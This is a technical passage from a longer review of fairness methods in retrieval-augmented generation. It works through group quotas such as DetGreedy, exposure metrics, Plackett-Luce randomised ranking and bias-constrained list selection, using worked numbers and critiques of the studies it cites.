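Anyone who changes the model, the prompt or the number of documents should estimate the weights again. This can take far fewer replies than the published grid. Randomly picking a woman 60% of the time at a given rank only mixes results from lists with a woman there and lists with a man there, so running each possible list once gives the same information without the noise from random picks. Five documents give 32 possible lists, so the 220 gender questions would need 7,040 replies instead of 53,460.

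If interactions among three or more documents are negligible, half of those lists, the 16 with an odd number of women, are enough to estimate the intercept, the five weights and all ten interactions between pairs of ranks. Asking each question twice, once with the two options in each order, brings the total back to 7,040 replies and removes the option-order effect from b.

The fitted formula should then be tested on the system's ordinary lists, because the group at each rank in the experiment is unrelated to the question. A real retriever may rank women first for questions about nurses and men first for questions about engineers, and the model may already favor the same group on each kind of question. If half the questions are of each kind and the average retrieval bias at every rank is zero, the formula would predict only the intercept. It would miss any extra effect that documents have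 on questions where the model's answers change most easily.

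## Setting group quotas in the retrieved list

A quota sets how many of the k places in the retrieved list each group must have. A short program can apply it to the reranker's scores just before the cut-off. Unlike fitting position weights, which takes thousands of replies from each model, using a quota requires no model replies.

Geyik and colleagues developed a simple version for LinkedIn, called DetGreedy. At every rank, their rounding rule gives each group a minimum (its target share of the places so far, rounded down) and a maximum (rounded up). The program fills the list from the top:

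1. Sort each group's documents by relevance score.
2. At each rank, check whether any group would fall below its minimum. If one would, take its highest-scoring remaining document.
3. If none would, take the highest-scoring remaining document from any group still below its maximum.

Suppose the student's search for notable agronomists finds five biographies of men, scoring 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.80, and three of women, scoring 0.84, 0.79 and 0.70. With a target of 40% women, the program chooses as follows:

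| Rank | 40% of the places so far | Minimum number of women | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | man, 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | man, 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1 | woman, 0.84 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1 | man, 0.88 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2 | woman, 0.79 |

Ranking by relevance alone would include only one woman, in fifth place. The quota replaces the man with a relevance score of 0.85 with the woman at 0.79, which lowers total relevance by 1.4%, from 4.39 to 4.33.

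### Share of places and share of exposure

The women now have 40% of the places, but they are in third and fifth, the lowest ranks the rule allows. If attention falls as 1/log₂(1 + rank), they have about 30% of the exposure, compared with 13% before. The same eight biographies give these results for other targets:

| Target for women | Women's ranks | Share of places | Share of exposure | Summed relevance |
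|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 20% | 13% | 4.39 |
| 40% | 3, 5 | 40% | 30% | 4.33 |
| 50% | 2, 4 | 40% | 36% | 4.33 |
| 60% | 2, 4, 5 | 60% | 49% | 4.15 |

Raising the target from 40% to 50% selects the same five people and only moves the women up. The target must reach 60% to give women about half the exposure, and that brings in the biography scoring 0.70. Keeping the five biographies from the 40% list and putting the women first and third loses less relevance. Women's exposure rises to 51%, and summed relevance stays at 4.33 because the generator receives the same texts.

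Rounding the women's minimum up instead of down would produce that order. But rounding the men's minimum up as well would require first place to go to both a woman and a man. Rounding down avoids this contradiction but disadvantages whichever group has the lower scores.

Tikoo compared a count quota with an exposure target in a small RAG experiment. GPT-4o mini received five biographies and listed influential people in a field, citing a biography for each. Each method had 80 trials:

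| Ranking method | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of citations | Biographies cited correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| By relevance | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Random, weighted by relevance | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Quota of about half the places | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Target of half the exposure | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

The quota's 29% is close to the share that two women near the bottom of a list of five would get in the worked case. The quota did not visibly reduce correct citations, while the exposure target lowered them by 25.5 points compared with ranking by relevance. But the exposure method also chose documents partly at random, and the purely random method lost 8.6 points without improving the balance, so randomness probably explains some of the exposure method's loss. A method that chose the best five documents under a quota and then reordered them might avoid much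 of that loss, but the experiment did not test one.

Whether places or exposure is the better target depends on the generator. If a model gives every position equal weight, a group with 40% of the places has 40% of the influence. Exposure is the better guide for Llama, which gave most weight to early ranks in tests by Zhao and colleagues. Tikoo's results don't show which target is better for GPT-4o mini, because the women's 35% of citations under the quota lies between their share of exposure and their share of places.

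### Quotas with more groups, and in a live product

Geyik and colleagues proved that DetGreedy always meets every minimum with two or three groups, provided no group runs out of documents, but that this guarantee does not hold with four or more. Suppose a system groups biographies by four world regions, with targets of 34%, 26%, 20% and 20%. If the first two regions have the highest scores, DetGreedy gives them the first four places. At fifth place, the minimum for each of the other two regions rises to one biography, but only one place is available, so one region misses its minimum.

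Geyik and colleagues offer three alternatives to DetGreedy. Two look ahead to find which group's minimum must be met soonest, and the third can revise earlier choices. They proved that the third always meets the minimums for any number of groups. In simulations with 2 to 10 groups, DetGreedy preserved relevance best, but the others were more reliably fair when there were many groups.

LinkedIn tested DetGreedy for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom received the rebalanced results. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100 results, the worse-off gender went from about 77% of its target share to about 99%. The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly.

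This is good evidence that a quota can work at scale without harming a product, but weaker evidence that a quota in RAG would sacrifice little relevance. A recruiter's search can match a great many people, so the next qualified woman may score almost as high as the man she replaces. A collection with six biographies of women agronomists offers far fewer documents to choose from, so the next one may be much less relevant than the document it replaces.

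*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, an outside audit by Behzad, Devic and colleagues, was less favourable. The auditors collected rankings of around 26,000 candidates from 78 searches, mostly in 2025. They found minority groups under-represented in the early ranks of many searches, and gender disparities within the first 100 places. This doesn't show that the algorithm failed, because the auditors used a cheaper version of the product that identifies only people within three degrees of the account holder. A list balanced over all matching candidates could therefore look unbalanced to them. They also relied on LinkedIn's published descriptions of the system, which may be out of date.

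### Why better relevance ranking does not rebalance

A better reranker can reduce the need for quotas by finding relevant women whom a cruder one missed. But a list of relevant documents gets a perfect relevance score even if it includes only men.

In the collection with 30 relevant biographies, 24 are of men and 6 are of women. If all 30 are equally relevant, a perfect reranker could return them in any order. If it orders them at random, about 30% of its lists of five will contain no biographies of women.

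*Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* provides some evidence on real rerankers. It compared three that write out their reasoning (Rank1, Qwen3-Reranker and ReasonRank) with three that do not (MonoT5, RankZephyr and RankLLaMA). Each reordered the top 500 articles for the TREC queries. AWRF, on which 1 is best here, stayed between 0.33 and 0.35 while relevance changed greatly:

| Change | nDCG (relevance) | AWRF (group balance) |
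|---|---|---|
| Rewriting keyword queries as natural language, with BM25 | 0.247 to 0.540 | 0.338 to 0.336 |
| Reranking the combined results of two retrievers with RankZephyr | 0.416 to 0.765 | 0.344 to 0.336 |
| Reranking the same results with Rank1 | 0.416 to 0.763 | 0.344 to 0.343 |

Statistical tests found that every reranker's list was equivalent in balance to the list it started from. However, the tests counted any difference under 0.05 as equivalent, and that threshold is more than three times the spread among all the AWRF scores in the comparison. Lists of ten may also be too short to show an improvement. The flat scores therefore support the argument without proving it. None of the prompts mentioned fairness, so the study does not show what a reranker would do if asked for balance.

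### A gender-balanced top five

Park and colleagues tested a quota on answers as well as lists. As a baseline for their own method, which retrains the reranker, they applied Geyik's approach to balance the top five documents between men and women. It made the answers less balanced on one dataset and more balanced on the other:

| | RoMQA, before | RoMQA, balanced | TREC, before | TREC, balanced |
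|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute disparity | 0.0169 | 0.0193 | 0.0156 | 0.0112 |
| Accuracy ("Both") | 55.1% | 55.4% | 89.9% | 92.1% |

For RoMQA, Park and colleagues suggest that balancing mostly swapped documents about people other than the two candidates. The candidates' own articles were usually in the top five already (85% to 98% of the time, depending on the topic and gender). Suppose a question asks about Hana Meisel and Theodor Bergmann, and the top five documents are their two articles and three about other women. A quota of two men replaces one of those three with a document about another man. The list goes from 20% to 40% male, but the evidence about Meisel and Bergmann stays the same.

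This explains why the quota did little good, but not why it did harm. Most of the increase comes from Southeast Asia, a topic with only 21 questions, where the lean towards women grew from 0.0409 to 0.0576. Without that topic, the mean would be about 0.014 both before and after the quota. The result is better evidence that the quota was ineffective than that it makes answers less fair, though only two of the nine topics moved closer to balance.

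On TREC, 32% of the articles in the original top fives were not about a person. Such articles are unlikely to help a model decide whether two people are relevant to a topic. The quota limits them, since they can take a place only if each gender can still reach its minimum. If the minimum was two of each gender, at most one of the five articles could be about something other than a person, compared with an average of 1.6 before. Park and colleagues suggest that the quota made the input more informative by replacing these articles with biographies.

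The rise in accuracy fits this explanation. Before balancing, 6.4% of replies named only one person. If the extra 2.2 points of "Both" replies all came from that group, single-name replies would have fallen by about a third, and an unchanged preference for men would produce a disparity about a third smaller. The disparity actually fell by 28%. The benefit on TREC may therefore have little to do with gender balance. Filling the same places with biographies regardless of gender would test this.

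The improvement also came mainly from the three topics with the largest leans towards men: actors and filmmakers, medicine, and sociology. Answers about former countries went from a lean of 0.0083 towards men to a lean of 0.0121 towards women. A quota applies the same rule to every topic, whichever group the answers favoured beforehand.

### Correcting the answer for the remaining skew

A list can satisfy a quota and still be uneven. With five places and an equal target, one group always has an extra place. Haque, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fair RAG*, combine a quota with a correction to the generator's output. Their pipeline has three stages and retrains no model:

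1. The Fair Greedy Reranker builds the list from the top, keeping the mix close to the target at every rank.
2. The Residual Slate Bias Estimator measures how much skew is left, using a version of NDKL with a sign. The sign supplies the direction of the skew, which ordinary NDKL does not show.
3. Confidence-Gated Logit Calibration uses that estimate to adjust the model's logits, the scores it gives to possible outputs before turning them into probabilities. The adjustments are small and focus on close decisions.

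The method can reduce bias in close decisions while leaving confident answers unchanged. In an invented example, a model has to decide whether a biography describes a surgeon or a nurse, and the correction moves the scores 0.2 towards nurse. If surgeon was ahead by 0.1, its probability falls from 52.5% to 47.5% and the answer changes. With a lead of 3, the probability falls only from 95.3% to 94.3%, so the answer stays the same.

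Haque and colleagues tested the pipeline on classifying people's occupations. Its lists had lower NDKL than those of every method they compared it with, whether the retriever matched words or compared meanings. The pipeline also produced the lowest disparity in the model's output, on measures such as risk difference (the gap between two groups in how often they receive a given outcome), and largely preserved utility. The correction can also target equal opportunity, which compares the groups only among people for whom the outcome is correct.

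The low NDKL is unsurprising, because the reranker is designed to balance groups at every rank and NDKL measures balance at every rank. The lower disparity in the output matters more, but it results from the whole pipeline, so it can't be attributed to the quota alone.

The third stage also assumes that skew in the list predicts skew in the answers. This is doubtful for the questions that Park and colleagues used, where the system favoured the person whose article more often reached the top five in only half of the cases. If a model leans towards men while its documents lean towards women, a correction based on the documents would increase the model's lean towards men. The stage also needs access to the model's logits, which rules out services that return only text.

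### An adjustable fairness parameter

*Stochastic Retrieval for Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Clinical RAG* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2026) offers a setting that trades balance against accuracy without using quotas. The system reads a hospital discharge summary, retrieves similar past cases and chooses the patient's main procedure from four options. The generator, Llama 3.1 8B, receives only the procedure titles from the past cases. The data are 4,485 summaries from MIMIC-III, a public collection of critical-care records.

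The system draws cases at random but favors better matches, and the fairness parameter, α, controls how strongly. A high α makes the draw close to an ordinary ranking by relevance, and a low α makes it more even. Lunardi and colleagues used almost nine million prompts to test four values of α and five list lengths from 5 to 100, with 100 draws for each combination.

They measure balance with a version of AWRF on which 0 is best, every position counts equally, and the target is the mix in the whole collection (57% men). The results for gender were:

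| Retrieval | Accuracy, men / women, k = 5 | AWRF, k = 5 | Accuracy, men / women, k = 25 | AWRF, k = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 78% / 80% | 0.175 | 77% / 78% | 0.080 |
| α = 2 | 78% / 80% | 0.176 | 77% / 78% | 0.082 |
| α = 4 | 87% / 89% | 0.199 | 88% / 89% | 0.106 |
| α = 8 | 87% / 89% | 0.287 | 89% / 89% | 0.205 |
| Ordinary ranking | 92% overall | 0.324 | about 90% overall | 0.257 |

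Lunardi and colleagues consider α = 4 with more than five cases the best compromise. With 25 cases, this setting cuts the imbalance by more than half and lowers accuracy by one or two points compared with an ordinary ranking of the same length. Compared with the best ordinary ranking, which uses five cases, it lowers accuracy by between three and four points. That loss is close to a third of the 12 points that retrieval had added to the 80% accuracy without any retrieved cases.

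The lists look fair at the lowest settings because retrieval there has almost stopped selecting by relevance. If AWRF here is the gap between the men's share of the list and their share of the collection, random lists would average 0.177 with five cases and 0.079 with 25. The scores at α = 1 are almost identical to these averages. Accuracy at that setting is no better than without retrieved cases, and with 25 cases it is worse.

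The imbalance in the ordinary ranking may also have a medical reason. A woman who had a gynaecological operation should match other women's records. If every patient's five cases were all of the patient's own gender, AWRF would be 0.49, even though nothing would be wrong with the matches. With ordinary ranking, accuracy differed between groups by about one point or less, and the difference was generally not statistically significant, so there was little inequality in performance for rebalancing to reduce on this task.

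The parameter had much less effect on ethnicity. With five cases, AWRF was 0.172 for ordinary ranking and 0.166 at α = 1. The protected groups are also very broad, since each includes everyone outside the largest category. For religion, the protected group is the 62% of patients not recorded as Catholic. Lunardi and colleagues acknowledge that merging groups can hide differences within the merged group.

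Unlike a quota, this method needs no group labels when it selects documents, but it can only move lists towards the mix of groups in the collection. White patients make up 80% of this collection, so no value of α would reliably give other patients half the places.

### How quotas fail

A group may have too few relevant documents to fill its quota. Suppose the second woman's biography in the worked case scored 0.30 instead of 0.79 because it mentions farming only in passing. The quota would still select it, and summed relevance would fall from 4.39 to 3.84. Geyik and colleagues assume that each group has enough candidates, and suggest falling back on another group if one runs out. That rule would not help here, because the list of women isn't empty. A minimum relevance score would help if the system left the quota unmet whenever none of the group's remaining documents reached that score.

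A group is less likely to run short of documents when the candidate pool is larger. If 20% of the relevant documents in a large collection are about women, and retrieval ignores gender, a pool of 10 will contain fewer than two documents about women 38% of the time, compared with 1% for a pool of 30. When a group is short of documents, a second search aimed at that group may find more.

Wrong labels can make a quota fail without anyone noticing. Behzad and colleagues inferred gender mainly from first names, and their labels agreed with manual checks of 5,700 profiles 95% of the time. Even at that accuracy, errors matter more for the smaller group. If the retrieved documents are about 24 men and 6 women, and the error rate is 5% for both, the system would on average label 5.7 women and 1.2 men as women. About one in six of the documents available for the women's quota would be about a man.

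The quota also takes the highest-scoring documents first, and those may be the mislabelled ones. In the worked case, suppose the man at 0.85 is labelled "woman". The program puts him third and the woman at 0.84 fifth, then stops because it has found two "women". The generator receives the same five biographies as it would have without a quota. A check based on the same labels would show women with 40% of the places and 30% of the exposure, when they actually have 20% and 13%.

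Finally, a quota can be met with documents about people the question does not concern. In the illustration by Wu and colleagues, the model received two passages about Hana Meisel and one about Theodor Bergmann. Adding a passage about another male agronomist would give each gender two passages, but Bergmann would still have half as many as Meisel. When a question names its candidates, the system should count passages for each candidate rather than each gender. A gender quota is better suited to the student's open request for notable agronomists, since any relevant biography could supply a name for the answer.

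## Randomising the order so that useful documents share exposure

A quota sets how many places each group gets, but the same people fill those places every time. With a target of 40% women, the two highest-scoring women agronomists appear in every list of five, while the other four in the collection never appear, even if their biographies are just as useful. A randomised ranking changes the list from one request to the next, so that documents of similar merit each appear some of the time.

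### Why a fixed list shuts useful documents out

Diaz and colleagues propose a principle of equal expected exposure, under which equally relevant documents should receive the same average exposure for a given question. A fixed ranking always violates this for human readers, because they pay most attention to the top. Kim and Diaz assume equal attention to every document above the cut-off, so a fixed ranking can treat useful documents equally if they all fit. If they don't all fit, those below the cut-off receive no exposure on any request.

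Suppose a question has four useful documents and the model receives two. A fixed ranking gives two of them an exposure of 1 and the other two an exposure of 0. Each request has two places for four documents, so an equal share is 2/4 = 0.5, which means appearing in half of the lists. With m useful documents and k places, the target is

exposure of each useful document = k/m if m > k, and 1 otherwise

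When m is greater than k, the target for each document that isn't useful is 0. An ideal ranker such as Kim and Diaz's oracle, which puts the useful documents first in random order, would meet these targets. If all 30 biographies of agronomists were useful, each would appear, on average, in one of every six five-document lists.

### Drawing a list at random

A live system doesn't know which documents are useful, so it has to rely on its relevance scores. The usual method, Plackett-Luce sampling, fills the list from the top. It draws one document for first place, with higher-scoring documents more likely to win, then removes the winner and draws again for second place. In Kim and Diaz's version, the chance that document d wins the next place is

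exp(s_d^α) ÷ (sum of exp(s^α) over the documents not yet placed)

Here s is the retriever's score, rescaled so that the worst candidate gets 1 and the best gets 2. The parameter α controls the randomness. At α = 0 every order is equally likely, and as α grows the lists approach the ordinary ranking.

Drawing one place at a time is slow when a system needs many lists. *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* (Oosterhuis, 2021) describes a faster method. For each document, the program picks a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates G = −ln(−ln U), known as Gumbel noise, and adds G to s^α. It then sorts the documents by the total. Each order has exactly the same probability as when places are drawn one at a time, and producing one takes no longer than sorting.

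For example, if α = 2, a top document with s = 2 and a weaker one with s = 1.6 score 4 and 2.56 before the noise is added. If the random numbers are 0.30 for the top document and 0.80 for the weaker one, the noise is −0.19 and 1.50. The totals are 3.81 and 4.06, so this time the weaker document ranks higher.

The effect of a given α depends on how a study turns scores into weights. Diaz and colleagues used s^α as the weight, without the exponential. With scores from 1 to 2 and α = 4, the best document would be 16 times as likely as the worst to be ranked first under their formula, and over three million times as likely under Kim and Diaz's. At α = 1, Kim and Diaz's ratio is only 2.7, so lists drawn from a large collection are close to random. Lunardi and colleagues also got near-random lists at α = 1 in their clinical test.

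### Disparity and relevance

Kim and Diaz evaluate the lists with two measures from Diaz and colleagues. If ε is a document's average exposure and ε* its target, the squared distance between them, summed over all documents, is

Σ(ε − ε*)² = Σε² − 2Σεε* + Σε*²

**Expected exposure disparity (EE-D)** is Σε². The exposures always add up to k, so EE-D is highest when the same k documents always take the k places and lowest when all documents share exposure equally. **Expected exposure relevance (EE-R)** is Σεε*, which is high when the exposure goes to useful documents. The last term is constant for a given question. Kim and Diaz divide each measure by its maximum, so both have a maximum of 1.

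An invented pool of six documents shows how the measures behave. Four are equally useful biographies, two of men (rescaled scores 2.0 and 1.8) and two of women (1.6 and 1.4). The other two are articles that add nothing (1.2 and 1.0). The model receives two of the six documents.

| Ranking | Man, 2.0 | Man, 1.8 | Woman, 1.6 | Woman, 1.4 | Two useless articles, total | EE-D | EE-R | Distance from target |
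|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| α = 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| α = 2 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| α = 1 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| α = 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Ideal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

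The fixed ranking has perfect relevance but the worst possible disparity. The fully random ranking has the lowest disparity, but it isn't the best result either, because it gives a third of the places to useless articles. Of the sampled rankings, α = 1 comes closest to the target, although it still gives 22% of its places to useless articles.

EE-D is easier to interpret as a number of documents sharing the available places. If r documents share k places equally, the normalised EE-D is k/r. With five places, a score of 0.5 is equivalent to ten documents sharing them equally, and a score of 0.2 to 25 documents.

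The scores are imperfect but still worth using. Diaz and colleagues compared Plackett-Luce sampling with a method that ignores the scores and swaps random pairs of documents in the ranking. In their tests on search results and film recommendations, Plackett-Luce sampling kept more relevance at every level of disparity.

### What randomisation did to answers

Kim and Diaz tested the method on LaMP, a benchmark in which a model has to imitate or predict a particular user from that user's past documents. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) lists six of LaMP's seven tasks: choosing which of two papers a researcher would cite, tagging films, predicting product ratings, writing news headlines, writing titles for papers and paraphrasing tweets. The seventh is writing email subject lines.

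Kim and Diaz gave the model one document at a time and labelled the document useful if the answer scored higher than with no document. They combined three retrievers (BM25, SPLADE and Contriever) with four generators (Flan-T5-Small, Flan-T5-Base, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2). For each question, they drew 100 lists of five documents at each value of α (1, 2, 4 and 8) and averaged the quality of the resulting answers.

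Most questions had far more useful documents than places. On headlines with Flan-UL2, users had an average of 202 past articles, of which 54 were useful. With five places to share, each useful article has a target exposure of only 0.09.

Kim and Diaz then grouped the results by normalised EE-D. The table shows six of the 24 systems for which they report figures. The "fixed" column gives answer quality with the ordinary ranking, as a fraction of the best observed for that generator. The other columns give the change from that value, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

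| Task and system | Fixed | EE-D below 0.2 | From 0.2 to 0.4 | From 0.4 to 0.6 | From 0.6 to 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, BM25 + Flan-UL2 | 0.381 | −0.07* | +0.06* | +0.07* | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Headlines, SPLADE + Flan-T5-XXL | 0.342 | −0.06* | +0.09* | +0.05* | +0.03 | +0.04* |
| Headlines, Contriever + Flan-UL2 | 0.449 | −0.15* | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Citations, BM25 + Flan-T5-XXL | 0.531 | −0.07* | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.11* |
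| Citations, Contriever + Flan-UL2 | 0.620 | −0.16* | −0.09 | −0.05 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Citations, SPLADE + Flan-T5-Small | 0.241 | −0.03 | −0.22 | +0.19 | −0.04 | +0.14 |

Near-uniform sampling (EE-D below 0.2) lowered answer quality for all 24 systems, significantly for 21. With more moderate randomisation (EE-D above 0.2), 85 of 96 comparisons showed no significant change, ten showed a significant gain and one showed a significant loss. Kim and Diaz write that every significant change in this range was an improvement, but their table shows a significant loss of 0.02 for Contriever with Flan-T5-Small on headlines. Chance alone would produce about five significant results in 96 tests, split between gains and losses, so at least some of the gains are probably real.

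However, a change that isn't statistically significant can still be a real loss. After Kim and Diaz removed questions with only one useful document, the citation task with Flan-T5-Small had 51 questions left. Its changes across the three retrievers range from −0.29 to +0.19, and none is significant. The questions in each column can also differ. A user with a short history can't have a very low EE-D, because there aren't enough documents to share the places, so some columns may contain easier questions than others. Comparing the same questions at each value of α would avoid this problem.

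The gains also seem to depend on how good the original ranking was. On headlines, Contriever with Flan-UL2, the best system with a fixed ranking, did not improve significantly when the order was randomised. BM25 with the same generator rose from 0.381 to about 0.45 at moderate randomisation, roughly matching Contriever's score with a fixed ranking. Randomising may partly have made up for a poor ranking.

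With 54 useful documents, equal sharing implies an EE-D of 0.09, which is in the range where quality fell, so these results don't show that every useful document can have an equal share without lowering quality. The ideal ranker could reach that value without losing quality because all five documents would still be useful, but a sampler based on ordinary scores reaches it only by including many documents that aren't useful.

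### Why it sometimes helped

Kim and Diaz offer three explanations, each based on earlier findings. The generator may make better use of a document in a different position. The highest-scoring documents may include distracting ones, which randomisation sometimes removes. Random documents may also improve answers themselves.

Later work supports the second explanation best. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* found at least one highly distracting passage in the top ten for over 60% of questions, and stronger retrievers returned more harmful ones. It found little evidence that position matters. Shuffling the top five passages raised accuracy from 68.5% to 71.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 74.3% to 74.6% for Llama 3.3 70B.

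The third explanation looks doubtful. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment that had suggested random documents were beneficial. It reproduced the result with the original models and settings, which limited answers to 15 tokens (words or parts of words) and cut some of them short. With newer models, ordinary chat prompts and room for longer answers, the benefit shrank or disappeared. *More Documents, Same Length* (2025) found that larger models improved as the number of random paragraphs grew, but models did best with only the supporting documents. Random text may just be less harmful than text that looks relevant but isn't.

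A simpler reason also helps explain why randomisation reduced quality so little in this experiment. Every LaMP document comes from the user's own history, and about 31% of those for the headline task were labelled useful, though this share may be too high because any increase in the score counted. At that rate, even a random draw of five documents would include one or two useful ones on average, whereas a random draw from a general encyclopedia would almost never include one. A system that draws from a large pool of weak candidates would therefore probably lose more quality than Kim and Diaz's did.

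The Flan generators are also old, dating from 2022 and 2023, and the smallest has only about 80 million parameters. Kim and Diaz chose this type of model, with short lists, partly to make equal attention a reasonable assumption. Current models can read much longer lists, so a system could sometimes include all the useful documents instead of rotating them. These models may also be better at ignoring useless documents. The same EE-D may not be safe for them, so it would need testing first.

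Kim and Diaz's scoring puts randomisation at a disadvantage because it compares each answer with a single reference answer. A different set of documents may lead to a different headline that is just as good but would score lower.

### Documents that the answer doesn't use

To estimate which documents the generator used, Kim and Diaz applied a second model to check whether each document's text implied the answer. The attribution rate is the share of the five documents that passed this check.

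As retrieval became fairer, the attribution rate fell. The rate closely followed ranking quality, which suggests that the model used the documents that helped and ignored the rest. In the six-document example, going from α = 2 to α = 1 raises the exposure of the second woman's biography from 0.17 to 0.29, but it also raises the combined exposure of the useless articles from 0.17 to 0.45.

Kim and Diaz also calculated disparity over the used documents alone. Fairer retrieval generally led to fairer use, though the gains were not equal. When many of the retrieved documents were only slightly useful, the generator could rely on a few good ones, making the distribution less equal again. This matters most where providers earn money from retrieval. Kim and Diaz warn that a system that pays for every retrieved document could pay for irrelevant ones.

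The attribution test has a weakness on some tasks. A past product review can hardly imply that the next rating will be 4, even if the model relied on that review, so the attribution results are easier to trust for headlines and titles than for ratings or tags.

### Why equal documents don't make equal groups

Plackett-Luce sampling does not take groups into account. In the six-document example, all four biographies are equally useful, but the women's have lower scores. At α = 2, a man's biography has an average exposure of 0.68 and a woman's 0.24. At α = 1, the figures are 0.45 and 0.32. Only a completely random draw makes their exposure equal, and it gives a third of the places to useless articles.

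Biased scores can therefore make an apparently fair sampler unfair. Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness*, study this problem in rankers trained on clicks. If employers click less often on equally qualified women, the system learns to score the women as less relevant, and sharing exposure by estimated relevance gives them too little exposure. The paper estimates how much the scores underrate a group by comparing the two groups' scores over many queries, then corrects for it. The correction assumes that true relevance is distributed the same way in both groups overall, and will over- or undercorrect if it isn't.

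Even with perfect scores, equal exposure for all 30 agronomists would give women only one place in five. That meets the target based on the relevant pool but falls far short of equal shares for women and men.

Diaz and colleagues compared the two goals by training the same neural ranker with several objectives, using web pages grouped by low, medium or high link popularity. They summarised the trade-off between relevance and group balance as the area under a curve, where higher is better. Training for relevance alone scored 0.108 or 0.112, depending on the method. Training for equal exposure of documents improved this to 0.141, and training for equal exposure of groups improved it further, to 0.178. Dehghan and McDonald have since extended Kim and Diaz's measures of usefulness, exposure and attribution from documents to groups, with newer generators.

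### Steering the sampler towards a group target

Tikoo tested a count quota, ordinary Plackett-Luce sampling, and a version of it steered towards giving women half the exposure. The collection had 2,400 articles about women and 2,400 about men in 48 fields. GPT-4o mini received only the first 100 words of each article.

Ordinary sampling did not increase women's exposure, even though the collection was evenly split. It was 9.4%, compared with 12.5% under the standard ranking, a difference well within chance. Tikoo doesn't report α, so the cause is uncertain. Either the lists stayed close to the standard ranking, or the 50 candidates in each pool were already mostly men, in which case no value of α could have helped much.

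The steered sampler, which raised women's exposure to 52.3%, tracks their share as it builds each list. It makes women more likely to get the next place when their share is below half and less likely when it is above half. When too few places remain to reach the target any other way, it draws only from women.

Tikoo attributes the steered sampler's drop in correct citations, from 86.5% to 61.0%, to the promotion of less relevant documents. A lower cap on the correction might have preserved more correct citations. Tikoo set the cap at 1.0, and if relevance ran from 0 to 1, as is common, a correction of that size could raise the least relevant woman's score to that of the most relevant man. The measure is also ambiguous, because the model may have reasonably cited fewer people when some of the biographies didn't fit the question.

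The study is also limited to one small model and one retriever. Some lists under the count quota gave women no exposure, which should be impossible if about half of the places go to women, so the quota's average of 29.2% probably includes trials in which it failed. Two published test statistics also differ between the text and the tables. Recalculating them from the reported means and spreads gives 1.12 for the standard ranking against sampling and 10.86 for the count quota against the steered sampler, so the conclusions about exposure still hold.

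Tikoo's sampler corrects each list while building it, but 52.3% is an average, and women had 21% of the exposure in at least one trial and 72% in another. Gorantla, Bhansali and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Group-Fair Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Ex-Post Fairness*, propose a sampler that keeps each group's number of places within set limits in every list. It first draws a pattern of groups that satisfies the limits, such as man, woman, man, woman, man. It then fills each group's places by Plackett-Luce sampling within that group. In tests on two sets of loan data and one of film ratings, this usually kept more relevance than the methods they compared it with, though they did not test it in RAG.

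An alternative is to draw ordinary lists until one meets the limits. This would be practical for the student's search. If all 30 biographies had equal scores, about a quarter of random lists would include at least two women, so the system would need about four draws on average. But with many groups and tight limits, it would need too many draws to be practical.

Drawing the pattern first also helps when the scores are biased, because the sampler never compares a woman's score with a man's. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) describes a related method that needs only the order of documents within each group. If a retriever underrates all women by the same amount, their order among themselves stays the same, and so do the resulting lists.

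Changing the scores is a less reliable way to reach a group target. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026), in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, prove that no method that scores each document separately can always find the best trade-off between relevance and group fairness. This is true even if every document's true relevance and group are known, and even if the method adds randomness, as Plackett-Luce sampling does. Whether a woman's biography should move up depends on how many other women are among the candidates, which a separate score for each document can't take into account. The loss was much smaller when relevance had most of the weight. Singh and colleagues got better results by ranking for relevance first and then searching over whole lists, keeping several partly built lists at each step.

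A sampler that balances groups in every list has to give up equal exposure between documents. The pool for agronomists held 30 equally useful biographies, 24 of men and 6 of women. If every list reserved 40% of its places for women, with two women and three men, each woman's biography would appear in 33% of lists on average and each man's in 12.5%.

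## Maximising relevance under a limit on predicted bias

Zhao and colleagues limit the predicted bias of the answers, whereas quotas and samplers aim for a certain mix of documents regardless of its effect on the language model. The system can choose any documents in any order, provided that the formula fitted from position weights predicts an output bias score between −0.1 and +0.1. Among the choices within that limit, it looks for the one with the highest total relevance.

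For the gender test, the system chooses lists for all 220 questions together. The retriever supplies the 20 most relevant biographies for each question, and k of them go to the model. Let x(q, i, p) be 1 if document i takes place p for question q, and 0 otherwise. The problem is to

maximise Σ Rel(q, i) × x(q, i, p)

subject to −0.1 ≤ w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k + b ≤ 0.1

Here E_p is the women's share of place p minus the men's share, across all the questions. Each place holds one document, and no document can appear twice in the same list.

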